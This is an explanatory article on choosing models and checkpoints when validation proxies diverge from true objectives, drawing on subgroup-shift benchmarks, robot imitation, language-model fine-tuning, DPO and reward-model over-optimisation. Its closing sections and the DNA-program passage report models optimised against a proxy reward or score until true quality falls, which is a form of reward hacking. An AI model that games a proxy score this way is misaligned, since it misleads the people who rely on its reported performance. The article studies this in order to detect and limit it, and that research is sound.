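All the figures are worst-group accuracies on test data. CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. The task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men are the rare group. The other two methods also give extra weight to examples that are difficult for a model.

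The regret from tuning Just Train Twice on average accuracy was 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA. The choice of metric mattered more than the choice of training method. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice beat standard training by 14 points when both were tuned on worst-group accuracy, but fell 10 points below that same baseline when it was tuned on average accuracy instead. Liu and colleagues found that tuning on the average typically led to longer training and weaker regularisation (a penalty that keeps parameters small), both of which let a model fit the common groups more closely.

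To compute worst-group accuracy, someone has to record the group of each validation picture, so they tested how few pictures would do. The full Waterbirds validation set has about 1,200. With a fifth of it, worst-group accuracy was 84.0%. With a tenth, or 119 pictures, it was 86.9%, about the same as with the full set. With a twentieth, it fell to 76.0%. On CelebA it held at 82.2% even with a twentieth, which is 993 pictures. (The caption to these results says that the drop occurred on CelebA, but the figures show it on Waterbirds.)

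So about 60 pictures with group labels led to a much better choice than 1,200 pictures scored by average accuracy. There is only one result for each size, and the dip at a fifth of the full size suggests that chance moves these figures by a few points. The result for 119 pictures also depends on how the benchmark's creators built the validation set. They made waterbirds on land about 11% of the pictures, compared with 1.2% in the training data, so 119 pictures contain about 13 of them. At the training rate there would be one or two, too few to compare models on that group. A developer who wants to use a small holdout this way needs to deliberately find and include rare cases.

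DomainBed gives a less encouraging result for small holdouts. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried limiting the number of labelled images from the hidden domain instead of the number of evaluations on that domain, but abandoned this approach because the results varied too much.

Later work on subgroups supports the emphasis on model selection. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, from 2022, reported that group labels matter much more for choosing among models than for training them. *Change is Hard*, a 2023 comparison of many methods and kinds of subgroup shift, found that choosing the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class works surprisingly well and requires no group labels. This makes sense on Waterbirds, because a model that misclassifies waterbirds on land also has lower accuracy on waterbirds as a whole.

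### Harder cases do not necessarily change the winner

The size of the drop in performance is a poor guide to whether the ranking has changed. In one of Nagarsekar and colleagues' molecular tests, networks predict how readily a molecule dissolves in fat. The researchers designed the data split to make validation fail, using validation molecules that resembled the training molecules and deployment molecules with different core structures. Rank transfer was still 0.72. The network with the lowest validation error achieved roughly 69% of the possible improvement over a random pick, close to the 72% that the normal formula predicts.

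They also gradually increased the difference between the training and deployment data. On a task predicting how well molecules pass through intestinal cells, the chosen network's mean squared error rose from 0.35 in the mildest version to 0.83 in the most extreme, while rank transfer fell only from 0.52 to 0.40.

Models can rank in much the same order even when the deployment set is much harder than the validation set. The clearest evidence comes from a drug-response task where deployment involves new compounds and rank transfer was only 0.19. Nagarsekar and colleagues then moved examples that all the networks found hard into deployment and put easier ones into validation. They expected validation to get worse at ranking the networks, but rank transfer rose to 0.83 and 0.71 in two repeats. All the networks struggled with much the same examples, so moving these lowered every network's performance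 by a similar amount. They used the networks' own errors to build the split, so the high correlations don't show that validation would work on another drug-response task.

On Hydrophobic Core, the protein task in which every deployment variant works better than any training variant, choosing the network with the lowest validation error gave only about 5% of the possible improvement over a random pick. Trying 48 settings instead of 8 improved the chosen network on tasks where the validation ranking carried over to the test data, but not on this one. A search program that used validation scores to propose new settings ended with a median error of 23.3, compared with 22.8 for random settings.

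The rank transfer of 0.01 on the other protein task, which concerns the enzyme amylase, excludes networks that had collapsed, meaning that most of their internal units always output zero. The researchers excluded these after seeing the results, which typically left 11 of the 48 networks. With all 48 included, rank transfer was −0.75. The collapsed networks gave nearly the same prediction for every protein and did badly on validation, but they had some of the lowest errors in deployment. Always predicting the training average gave a deployment error of 1.15, compared with 2.54 for the network with the lowest validation error.

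A network that predicts the same value for every variant is useless to a biologist who wants to know which variants work best. Deployment error was therefore itself a poor proxy for the goal on this task. Using true labels from the right population doesn't solve the problem if a useless model can still score well on the metric.

### Signals that need no labels

Labels from deployment are often expensive, so researchers have looked for properties of the trained network that indicate a good model. One long-standing candidate is curvature, which is how sharply the training loss rises when the parameters change a little. A network in a flat region, where the loss rises only slightly, may depend less on accidental details of the training data and so do better on new cases.

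Nagarsekar and colleagues tested curvature and a measure that takes less computation, based on the size of the network's internal activations. Contrary to their expectation, such measures did not become more useful as validation became less reliable. On Hydrophobic Core, choosing the network with the lowest curvature gave a median error of 25.3, worse than the 23.0 for a random pick. Choosing by activation size gave about the same error as validation did. Combining activation size with validation gave a worse choice than validation alone in 22 of 30 repeats and a better one in 5.

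On the amylase task, the network chosen by the activation measure had a lower error than the one chosen by validation in all 20 repeats. But because the measure favors low activity, it had picked collapsed networks, in which typically 99.8% of the internal units were inactive. The advantage was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed the largely inactive networks.

On most of the tasks, activation size correlated with the generalisation gap, which is a network's deployment loss minus its training loss. But choosing the network with the smallest gap can select the worse network, even with a perfect measure of the gap. Suppose network F has a training loss of 1 and a gap of 3, while network G has a training loss of 3 and a gap of 2. G has the smaller gap, but its deployment loss is 5, compared with 4 for F.

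On Hydrophobic Core, choosing the smallest network worked better than choosing by validation, even though the best networks were wide. Several networks often tied for smallest, and the rule took the first on the list, so the learning rate and other settings were effectively random. These settings happened to work better in deployment than those chosen by validation.

These experiments used small networks and a few simple selection rules, so they don't rule out a better signal. Some of the label-free measures that Ericsson and colleagues tested on images worked fairly well.

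### A larger pool and one bad program

Fixed pools also let researchers separate the effect of selecting on the proxy from the effect of training on it. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, had a language model write programs that find short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. The proxy score came from 15 synthetic test problems, and the true objective was performance on real DNA for 53 proteins. Smith collected two pools of programs, 114 from one prompt and 88 from another. The model wrote each program in a fresh session, without building on earlier attempts in the pool.

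Smith then simulated drawing N programs at random and keeping the one with the best proxy score. As N grew, the kept program's score on real DNA fell in the pool of 114, but rose and then levelled off in the other pool. The difference came from one program in the pool of 114, which had the highest proxy score there, about 0.87, but did badly on real DNA. It is kept whenever it is drawn, which happens 13% of the time in a sample of 15 and half the time in a sample of 57. Among the other programs, proxy scores correlated fairly well with scores on real DNA.

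This is a real case of a rare, very large error. One program isn't enough to tell how common such errors are, and the second pool shows that a larger search doesn't always find one. Across the two pools, the program that scored highest on real DNA (0.876) had a middling proxy score of 0.802.

Repeatedly improving programs against the proxy did more damage. In one run, a language model kept revising its program in response to its proxy scores. The score on real DNA rose from 0.816 to 0.844 midway, then fell to 0.699, while the proxy score reached the highest value in the study. Programs from the final stages of several other searches scored around 0.6 on real DNA or found no patterns.

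### What separates the successes from the failures

The table shows some of these results. The last two rows give mean squared error, where lower is better, and the others give accuracy.

| Benchmark and method | What changes | Chosen on the proxy | Chosen on the true objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, standard training | Style of the pictures | 66.5% | 66.4% |
| Rotated MNIST, standard training | Angle of the digits | 98.0% | 97.8% |
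| Terra Incognita, standard training | Location of the camera | 46.1% | 53.0% |
| Colored MNIST, IRM | Direction of the colour clue | 52.0% | 67.7% |
| Waterbirds, Just Train Twice | Weight given to rare groups | 62.5% | 86.7% |
| Solubility in fat, 48 networks | Core structure of the molecules | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Hydrophobic Core, 48 networks | Range of protein function | 22.9 | 20.6 |

In the clear failures, the candidates differ in some trait that helps on the proxy and hurts on the true objective. The trait is reliance on colour in Colored MNIST, reliance on the background in Waterbirds, and small size combined with a low learning rate in Hydrophobic Core. If all the candidates have the trait equally, it hurts them all similarly, so their ranking stays the same. Selecting for the trait on validation data is also correct when it is just as useful in deployment.

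The regret therefore depends on the pool of models as well as the data. On Colored MNIST, selecting models with labels from the hidden domain raised accuracy by 16 points for IRM but only 6 for standard training. IRM's 20 settings probably produced some models that relied much less on colour, while the standard models were more alike. Adding a more robust training method to the pool may not help unless the developer also changes how they select a model.

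Developers can easily check for known shortcuts like colour and background by collecting a few cases in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. It is harder to predict that new camera locations, as in Terra Incognita, will disturb model selection more than a change from photographs to drawings does. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that every selection rule rests on an assumption about how the new domain relates to the old ones, and that developers can't test this assumption without data from the new domain. They recommend that anyone who proposes a training method for new domains also specify how to choose its hyperparameters.

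## Loss on held-out demonstrations against success at the task

In most of the benchmarks above, a model makes one prediction per case, and a wrong answer about one photograph has no effect on the next. Robots and language models take many steps in a row, and each step changes the situation they face at the next. Developers often train them to imitate demonstrations, in which a person or a stronger model performs the task. The new model learns to predict each step from what came before it. The obvious validation score is held-out loss, which measures how badly the model predicts demonstrations outside its training data, one step at a time, but the true objective is success when the model acts alone.

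### Why a good predictor can fail at the task

During validation, every prediction starts from a situation that the demonstrator reached. If the model gets step 10 wrong, step 11 still starts from the demonstrator's position, whereas in deployment it starts from wherever the mistake led. Skilled demonstrators seldom get into such situations, so the training data contains few examples of how to recover from them. A small error therefore tends to lead to a larger one, a problem roboticists call compounding errors.

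Suppose that a task has T steps and that a model errs with probability ε at each step that starts from a normal situation. If it never recovers from its first error, step t goes well only if all the steps so far did, which has probability (1 − ε)^t. So

expected number of bad steps = Σ [1 − (1 − ε)^t], summed over t from 1 to T.

Over a 100-step task, a model that has a 1% error rate and never recovers from a mistake takes about 37 bad steps on average. A second model with a 2% error rate that recovers by the next step takes only 2. Held-out error still favours the first model, because validation doesn't test what happens after a mistake. While the error rate times the number of steps is small, the first model's bad steps grow roughly with the square of the task's length, and the second model's grow only in proportion to it.

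Held-out loss can also rise while behaviour improves, because it depends on the probability the model gives the demonstrator's exact move, even when another move would have been just as good. In another invented example, each of 20 steps has two good moves, and demonstrators choose each half the time. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives the demonstrated move.

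| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first good move | 45% | 98% |
| Probability of the second good move | 45% | 1% |
| Probability of a bad move | 10% | 1% |
| Held-out loss per step | 0.80 | 2.31 |
| Chance of 20 steps without a bad move | 12% | 82% |

The late checkpoint has nearly three times the loss because half of the demonstrated moves are ones it hardly ever makes. Yet it is far better at the task. A developer who used early stopping on the loss would keep the early checkpoint.

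### Simulated robots

The best-known evidence comes from *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), known as robomimic after its software. The researchers had people steer robot arms by remote control and trained policies on the recordings. A policy chooses a robot's next action from its observations, and here it is usually a neural network. In simulation, the researchers could test each saved checkpoint with 50 attempts at the task, so they knew the true ranking of the candidates fairly well.

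Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, or the last checkpoint, gave a success rate 10% to 100% lower, in relative terms, than the best checkpoint's. These results used 10% of the demonstrations for validation. Mandlekar and colleagues then used 30% on two tasks to see if a larger validation set would help. On Square, where the robot has to fit a square nut over a rod, the best policy succeeded 80.7% of the time and the one with the lowest validation loss succeeded 2.7% of the time. On Transport, where two arms pass a hammer between them, the rates were 64.0% and 0.7%.

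These figures are averages over three training runs, and the winner's curse slightly inflates the best ones. With 50 attempts and a success rate of 80%, the standard error is about 6 points, which can't explain a gap of 78 points. That error could explain some of the sharp swings between neighbouring checkpoints, which Mandlekar and colleagues attribute to the mismatch between loss and success.

The loss usually reached its minimum between epochs 100 and 300, and the best success rates came much later. (An epoch here is a fixed number of updates, not a full pass through the training data.) In many runs the success rate kept climbing while the loss rose substantially. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the lowest loss would therefore have deployed a policy that had barely learned the task. More validation data would not fix this, because it would only give a more precise estimate of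 the same misleading loss.

Testing every checkpoint on real robots would have taken too long, so Mandlekar and colleagues used the last checkpoint of each run. These checkpoints lifted a cube in 96.7% of attempts, moved a can in 73.3%, and assembled a small stand and hung a tool on it in 3.3%. Their simulations suggest that earlier checkpoints might have done better.

### A real arm that never moved

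Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, made the comparison on a low-cost physical robot arm that had to pick up a green ball placed with two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations, measured the loss of 82 checkpoints on 25 held-out demonstrations, and compared it with success in 930 attempts on the robot.

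The training losses of the four kinds of policy aren't on a common scale, so Cowling also computed an action error, the average difference between the joint positions a policy outputs and those in the demonstration.

For each kind of policy, lower action error went with higher success, with rank correlations from −0.23 to −0.88. This was mostly because more demonstrations improved both, and the number of demonstrations alone would have produced correlations about as strong. Among policies trained on the same demonstrations with different random seeds, action error had no detectable relation to success. Most checkpoints had only ten attempts, so their success rates are uncertain by about 15 points, and this noise could hide a modest relation. Noise can't fully explain the results for SmolVLA, a small pretrained model, whose four versions trained on 200 demonstrations had action errors within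 about 1% of each other but got the arm moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten attempts.

Comparing different kinds of policy gave a worse result. With 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation between action error and success was +0.90, so policies with lower error generally succeeded less often. Diffusion Policy, which produces movements by gradually refining random noise, had the lowest error in the study when Cowling trained it on the original recordings, but it succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts. In 96% of the attempts, the arm never left its resting position.

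Part of this reversal is an artefact of how Cowling measured the error. Each policy outputs a series of movements and carries them out before looking again, and predictions get worse the further ahead they reach. Cowling scored each policy over the series it executes, which is 24 steps for Diffusion Policy, 50 for SmolVLA and another pretrained model, π0.5, and 100 for ACT, which predicts the movements directly. Diffusion Policy's error would therefore look low even if its predictions were no better than ACT's.

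Only SmolVLA and π0.5 have the same horizon. With 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA had an error of 4.98 and a success rate of 38%, while π0.5 had an error of 5.11 and a success rate of 73%. Cowling takes this as evidence that the reversal holds in a fair comparison. The two errors differ by less than 3%, so it seems safer to call them tied and conclude that action error did not reflect a 35-point difference in success.

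Nearly all of that difference came from how often the arm started moving. Among attempts in which it moved, SmolVLA succeeded 71% of the time and π0.5 73%. Across SmolVLA's checkpoints, action error had a correlation of only −0.18 with how often the arm started, but −0.81 with success once it had. The second correlation is the study's best evidence that held-out error can predict success, but it includes policies trained on different numbers of demonstrations, and the number of demonstrations could again explain much of the correlation.

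Validation couldn't detect the failure to start, because the demonstrator always moved. It may even have favoured policies with this fault, because the recordings began with a short pause before the demonstrator's first movement, and the correct prediction during the pause is to stay still. Cowling cut the pauses out of the training data and retrained Diffusion Policy. Success rose from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70, while the validation scores got slightly worse, though they come from different frames and are not strictly comparable. Cowling points to a similar problem in self-driving cars. In recordings of traffic, a stopped car usually stays stopped, so a model trained on them may fail to set off again.

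The lighting contributed too, because Cowling ran the tests in dimmer light than in the recordings. With the original Diffusion Policy checkpoints, the arm started in 2 of 50 attempts in dim light and 16 of 50 in brighter light. The change in lighting is an ordinary shift in the inputs, and a validation set filmed under the training conditions can't reveal its effect either.

The study also shows the loss rising while the action error falls. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA learn by repairing demonstrations that the training program has corrupted, at every level from slight to severe. After long training, the network pulls any corrupted input strongly towards movements it has memorised. Those movements don't quite match a new demonstration, so the loss averaged over all levels of corruption rises. The movement the policy outputs after the full series of repairs can still fit the situation better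 than before.

With every amount of data, the loss for these policies was lowest at the first saved checkpoint, then grew to between two and five times its starting value. Action error barely changed when there were few demonstrations and fell by up to 29% when there were many. Early stopping on the loss would have ended all of these runs a tenth of the way through. For ACT, whose loss is itself an error in the actions, the two measures agreed. Cowling tested only the final checkpoints on the robot, so it is unknown whether task success rose as action error fell.

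Cowling recommends using action error to decide when to stop training and to spot broken runs, but using attempts on the robot to choose between policies. Cowling also proposes a quicker test that might catch this particular failure, but has not run it. The developer would show each policy the opening frames of held-out demonstrations, when the arm is still at rest, and check whether the policy's output would move the arm within a second. All of these results come from one task on one arm, so they can't show how common the failure is elsewhere.

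### Language models trained past the lowest loss

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further on example answers, is therefore also a form of imitation. Its developers encountered the same conflict between held-out loss and task success years ago.

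*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, the predecessor to ChatGPT. OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with answers written by people. The validation loss began to rise after one pass through the data, but they trained for 16 passes because further training kept improving both human ratings and scores from a reward model. The reward model was trained on human comparisons to score answers. The researchers chose the final fine-tuned model by its reward-model score on validation prompts.

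That score was also a proxy, but a closer one, because the reward model scored the candidate model's own answers. Reward models trained on some labelers' preferences correctly predicted 69.6% of the other labelers' preferences, while the labelers agreed with one another only 73% to 77% of the time. These figures don't show how long such a score stays reliable once a model trains directly against it.

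Meta's *LIMA* (2023) reports the same pattern after fine-tuning on a small set of examples. The researchers tracked perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss, on 2,000 held-out examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. As training went on, both perplexity and ChatGPT's ratings of the model's answers rose. The researchers chose checkpoints by hand using 50 validation examples. A set this small can reveal only large differences between checkpoints, and ChatGPT's ratings are weak evidence of what people would prefer.

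*Instruct-SkillMix* (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 15 epochs and saved a checkpoint after each. Each checkpoint answered 100 held-out prompts, and a language model judged its answers against GPT-4 Turbo's. The checkpoint with the most wins, after a correction for length, came from epoch 11 and scored 29.77% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public benchmark of the same type. The paper contrasts it with a checkpoint that scored 16.5%, apparently the one with the lowest loss. The same judge graded both the validation answers and the benchmark, so some of this advantage may come from fitting that judge's biases.

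*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) avoids the problem of judges because a program can check the answers to its questions. Researchers from Stanford and New York University used demonstrations from a much larger model to train a small language model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. After every epoch, they measured the small model's loss on held-out demonstrations for 818 questions and had it answer 3,000 other questions with its own searches.

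In 10 of the 11 runs with a recorded loss curve, held-out loss was lowest after the first epoch. The best accuracy always came from the third epoch or later. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have given accuracy 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points below that of the best checkpoint, with a median gap of 3.9. In the run with the largest gap, accuracy was 45.4% after the first epoch and 52.1% after the sixth. These gaps are somewhat overestimated because the researchers used the same 3,000 answers both to find the best checkpoint and to measure its lead. With that many questions, the overestimate is probably at most one percentage point.

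The gap between the first-epoch checkpoint and the best one was also smaller with more data. It was 5.2 to 6.7 points with one demonstration per question, and 1.7 to 3.9 points with four. An epoch with four demonstrations per question contains four times as many updates, so the checkpoint at its end has learned more.

A drop of a few points is small compared with the near-total failures in robomimic. One likely reason is that the task was short, with at most five turns for the agent, including its final answer. The agent could also recover from some mistakes. If it wrote a search request in the wrong format, the program returned an error message and let it try again, whereas a robot that drops a nut in an awkward place gets no such help. The tasks differ in many other ways, though, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of length.

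The same researchers tested the compounding explanation more directly by changing the training data. The small model began a task, and the larger one took over at a random point and continued for a few steps. These continuations taught the small model what to do in situations that its own behaviour had produced. On the search task, adding two-step continuations raised accuracy 0.5 points above that of the best model trained only on full demonstrations, and cost 20% less to collect than that model's data. On a set of command-line tasks, three-step continuations raised accuracy by 5.4 points at 83% lower cost, though the 95% interval for the gain was wide, from 0.4 to 10.4 points.

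If full demonstrations leave out situations that matter for training, a validation set of full demonstrations will lack them too. A held-out set of continuations from situations a model produced might therefore be a better proxy. The study doesn't test this, and the situations would match only the model that produced them.

Some developers still choose checkpoints by validation loss, which is reasonable for some models. *HelpSteer3* (2025) trained a reward model for one epoch of 94 steps and kept the checkpoint from step 80, which had the lowest validation loss. A reward model scores finished answers and does not act on its own earlier outputs, so its errors don't compound, though it can still fail on answers unlike those in its validation set.

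### Ranking two written answers

After SFT, developers often train a model on preference pairs, in which a person or another model has marked one of two answers to a prompt as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method, trains the model directly on these pairs, without a separate reward model. A natural check on held-out pairs is ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one.

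Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured the ranking accuracy of several widely used models. Most scored below 60% on common preference datasets. On one validation set, four models trained on preferences scored between 40% and 42%. Long answers have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens, and people often prefer the longer answer, so Chen and colleagues also adjusted for length. The four models then scored 53% or 54%.

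Such low figures are possible because DPO rewards a change in the probabilities and not the resulting order. Let c be the factor by which training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The loss on that pair is

loss = −ln σ(β × ln c), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The developer sets β, which controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. Suppose the starting model gave the rejected answer 1,000 times the probability of the preferred one, and training has cut this to 10 times, so c is 100. With β = 0.1, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.49, but the model still gives the rejected answer the higher probability. Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely corrects a ranking that the starting model got wrong.

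Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Developers usually care more about win rate, which is how often a judge prefers an answer the model generates to one from a baseline model. Chen and colleagues found that the two measures moved together early in training, while the model was still close to its starting point, but in opposite directions once it had moved far away. Choosing among late checkpoints by ranking accuracy would therefore tend to select the worse ones. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound allows for this kind of breakdown.

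A follow-up, *Preference learning made easy* (2025), gives a more general reason. A good evaluation should account for both which answers people prefer and how often the model would produce them. Ranking accuracy on stored pairs does not measure the second, since a model may order two stored answers correctly even if it would never write either. The paper proves that, among evaluations based on preference data alone, only win rate and simple transformations of it account for both.

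Measuring win rate takes more work than measuring held-out loss, because each checkpoint has to generate new answers for a person or a model to judge. If the judge is a language model, its biases add systematic error to the win rate.

### Choosing a model that will be trained further

So far, the chosen checkpoint was the one that would itself be used for the task. Many developers of reasoning models use SFT only as a first stage before reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many problems and a program rewards correct answers. For them, the true objective in choosing an SFT checkpoint is accuracy after reinforcement learning.

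Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, ran supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by reinforcement learning hundreds of times on mathematics problems, using more than a million GPU hours. In one setting, with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, accuracy after SFT explained 43% of the variation in accuracy after reinforcement learning. With Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model, accuracy after SFT kept improving for up to four epochs on the same data, but accuracy after reinforcement learning stopped improving after two. SFT on the shortest example solutions raised accuracy quickly but led to clearly worse accuracy after reinforcement learning than SFT on a random selection.

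Kang and colleagues tested two other predictors. One was held-out loss. As the number of epochs grew, the loss eventually rose steeply, and models with a higher loss gained less from reinforcement learning. The other was pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model gives n answers to a problem and c of them are correct, the estimate for that problem is

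pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the n are all wrong.

In an invented example, one checkpoint always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves each problem in 40% of its attempts. The first has higher accuracy, 50% against 40%, but with 64 attempts per problem it still solves only half of them, while the second solves practically all. The type of reinforcement learning that Kang and colleagues used makes progress on a problem only when at least one attempt is correct, so the second checkpoint has far more to learn from.

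The table gives the rank correlation between the results that Kang and colleagues predicted from each measure and the actual results after reinforcement learning.

| What differs between the candidates | Model | Accuracy after SFT | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
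| Choice of training examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of training examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

The last two rows have no held-out loss figures because each candidate in them was trained on a different dataset with its own validation set. A low loss might therefore mean only that the validation examples were easy or uniform.

The 20-step example with two good moves helps to explain why this result differs from those for InstructGPT and the search agent, where rising loss was a bad reason to stop. The late checkpoint was much better at the task because it nearly always made the first good move, and its loss was high because it had almost stopped making the second. That does no harm if the developer deploys the checkpoint as it is. But suppose the developer instead trains it further with reinforcement learning, and one problem has a crucial step where only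 the second move works. The late checkpoint makes that move in 1% of attempts, so it has only about a 47% chance of making it at least once in 64 attempts. The early checkpoint is practically certain to do so. A rise in the loss can therefore reflect less variety in the model's moves, which matters much more for further training than for immediate deployment.

This explanation fits the evidence, but no study here tests it by comparing both uses of the same checkpoints across different tasks. In *SignalReasoner* (2026), developers acted on it when training a 3-billion-parameter model for signal-processing mathematics. The validation loss in SFT fell from 1.01 to about 0.68, then rose to 0.71. They attributed the rise to overtraining and thought it would leave the model with too little variety to explore, so they began reinforcement learning from an intermediate checkpoint.

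Kang and colleagues also don't show that the model with the lowest loss is the best starting point for reinforcement learning. They present the loss as a sign of how much a model will gain from that training, but the final result also depends on the model's accuracy beforehand. In most of their experiments, one epoch on a full set of examples gave a worse final result than two epochs on half of it. They suggest discarding any candidate that has both a higher loss and a lower accuracy than another, then ranking the rest by pass@64.

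Measuring pass@64 takes at least 64 attempts per problem, which requires a lot of compute when solutions are long, but still far less than reinforcement learning runs of up to five days each. To predict the final accuracy as well as the ranking, a developer can run reinforcement learning on a few candidates and fit a line to the results. Kang and colleagues tested only mathematics and one type of reinforcement learning. They also left a third model, Qwen3 4B, out of the correlations because its results after reinforcement learning were nearly the same whichever SFT checkpoint it started from.

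## When to stop training against a reward model

When no program can check a model's answers, reinforcement learning often uses a reward model to score them. The score usually keeps rising during training, but human ratings of the answers may stop rising much earlier, or fall, which researchers call over-optimisation. Finding the point where human ratings stop improving takes many human judgements at every checkpoint, which few researchers can afford.

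### A large reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues avoided that cost by using a model in place of the human judge. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model built for InstructGPT and treated its scores as the truth, making it what researchers call a gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, holding out 10% of the pairs to measure validation loss. Finally, they optimised a language model against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

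They measured how far the language model had moved by its KL divergence from the starting model. This is the average, over the optimised model's answers, of the natural logarithm of how much likelier the answer has become. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fit the gold scores well:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

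The starting model scores 0, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. The constants α and β depend on the proxy and on the optimisation method. Roughly, α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces that gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0 gives d = α/(2β), and the gold score there is α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but it is the value of d at the maximum.) For reinforcement learning, α − β × ln d − β = 0 gives d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gold score there is β × e^(α/β − 1).

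The table works through the best-of-n curve for the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Answers drawn per prompt | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| About 200 billion | 5.00 | 0 |

The gold score peaks at d = 2.5 and is back to zero at d = 5. Reaching d = 5 with best-of-n would take about 200 billion answers, which nobody would draw, so best-of-n rarely goes far past the peak. Reinforcement learning can easily go far past its peak, because d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps when there is no KL penalty. The two methods' distances aren't comparable, though, since reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence to reach its peak.

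### Why a held-out proxy score favours a late checkpoint

A developer without a gold model might keep some prompts out of training and use the proxy to score each checkpoint's answers to them. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, tracks a reward model's score on held-out prompts every five steps. Developers can use such scores to detect when a model has learned tricks that work only on the training prompts, but not to detect the reward model's own errors, which inflate the scores on new prompts too.

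In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the proxy score kept rising roughly in proportion to d, well past the point where the gold score peaked. The checkpoint with the highest proxy score is then the last one, however long the run, so choosing by proxy score selects a checkpoint past the gold peak whenever the run continues beyond it.

For best-of-n, rearranging the formula gives the cost of overshooting:

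gold score = α²/(4β) − β × (d − α/(2β))².

The selection regret is β times the squared distance from the peak. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, stopping at d = 3 loses 0.05, stopping at 4 loses 0.45, and stopping at 5 loses the entire gain of 1.25. A gold holdout therefore doesn't have to locate the peak exactly, and scoring a few widely spaced checkpoints on the true objective can prevent most of the loss.

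In the runs by Gao and colleagues, the gold score depended only on the KL divergence the model had reached, whatever the strength of the KL penalty. With a stronger penalty, the model followed the same curve but settled closer to its starting point, which is why they compare the effect to early stopping. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which made the proxy more misleading. They warn that these results may depend heavily on the training settings. If the results hold, choosing the penalty's strength requires the same true scores as choosing when to stop.

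Another remedy is to collect new comparisons during training. Suppose a developer divides the distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each. If every round follows the same curve and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by β × d × ln k, and the peak moves k times further out. Gao and colleagues derived the increase in gold score but did not test it, and the shift in the peak follows from their formula. Neither result can hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

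### How far a given number of comparisons will go

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons raised the gold score, but they found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Let M be the number of comparisons and K the KL budget, which is the largest KL divergence the developer allows. If the gold scores of possible answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, then

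expected gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min[K, ln(1 + 2pM)]).

Here p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. It stands for how well comparisons on some prompts carry over to others.

The data limit comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit a new prompt. The data give no information about any other answer, so even using them perfectly amounts to choosing the best of about 2pM. The expected maximum of n normal draws is at most σ × √(2 ln n). The KL limit follows because the gain can't exceed K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ × √(2K). It can't be improved by much, because there is a dataset and a selection method whose gain grows at the same rate.

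To test the law, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The training prompts were 1,000 real user requests from Chatbot Arena, with 300 pairs of answers to each. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons and ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score it reached at any N.

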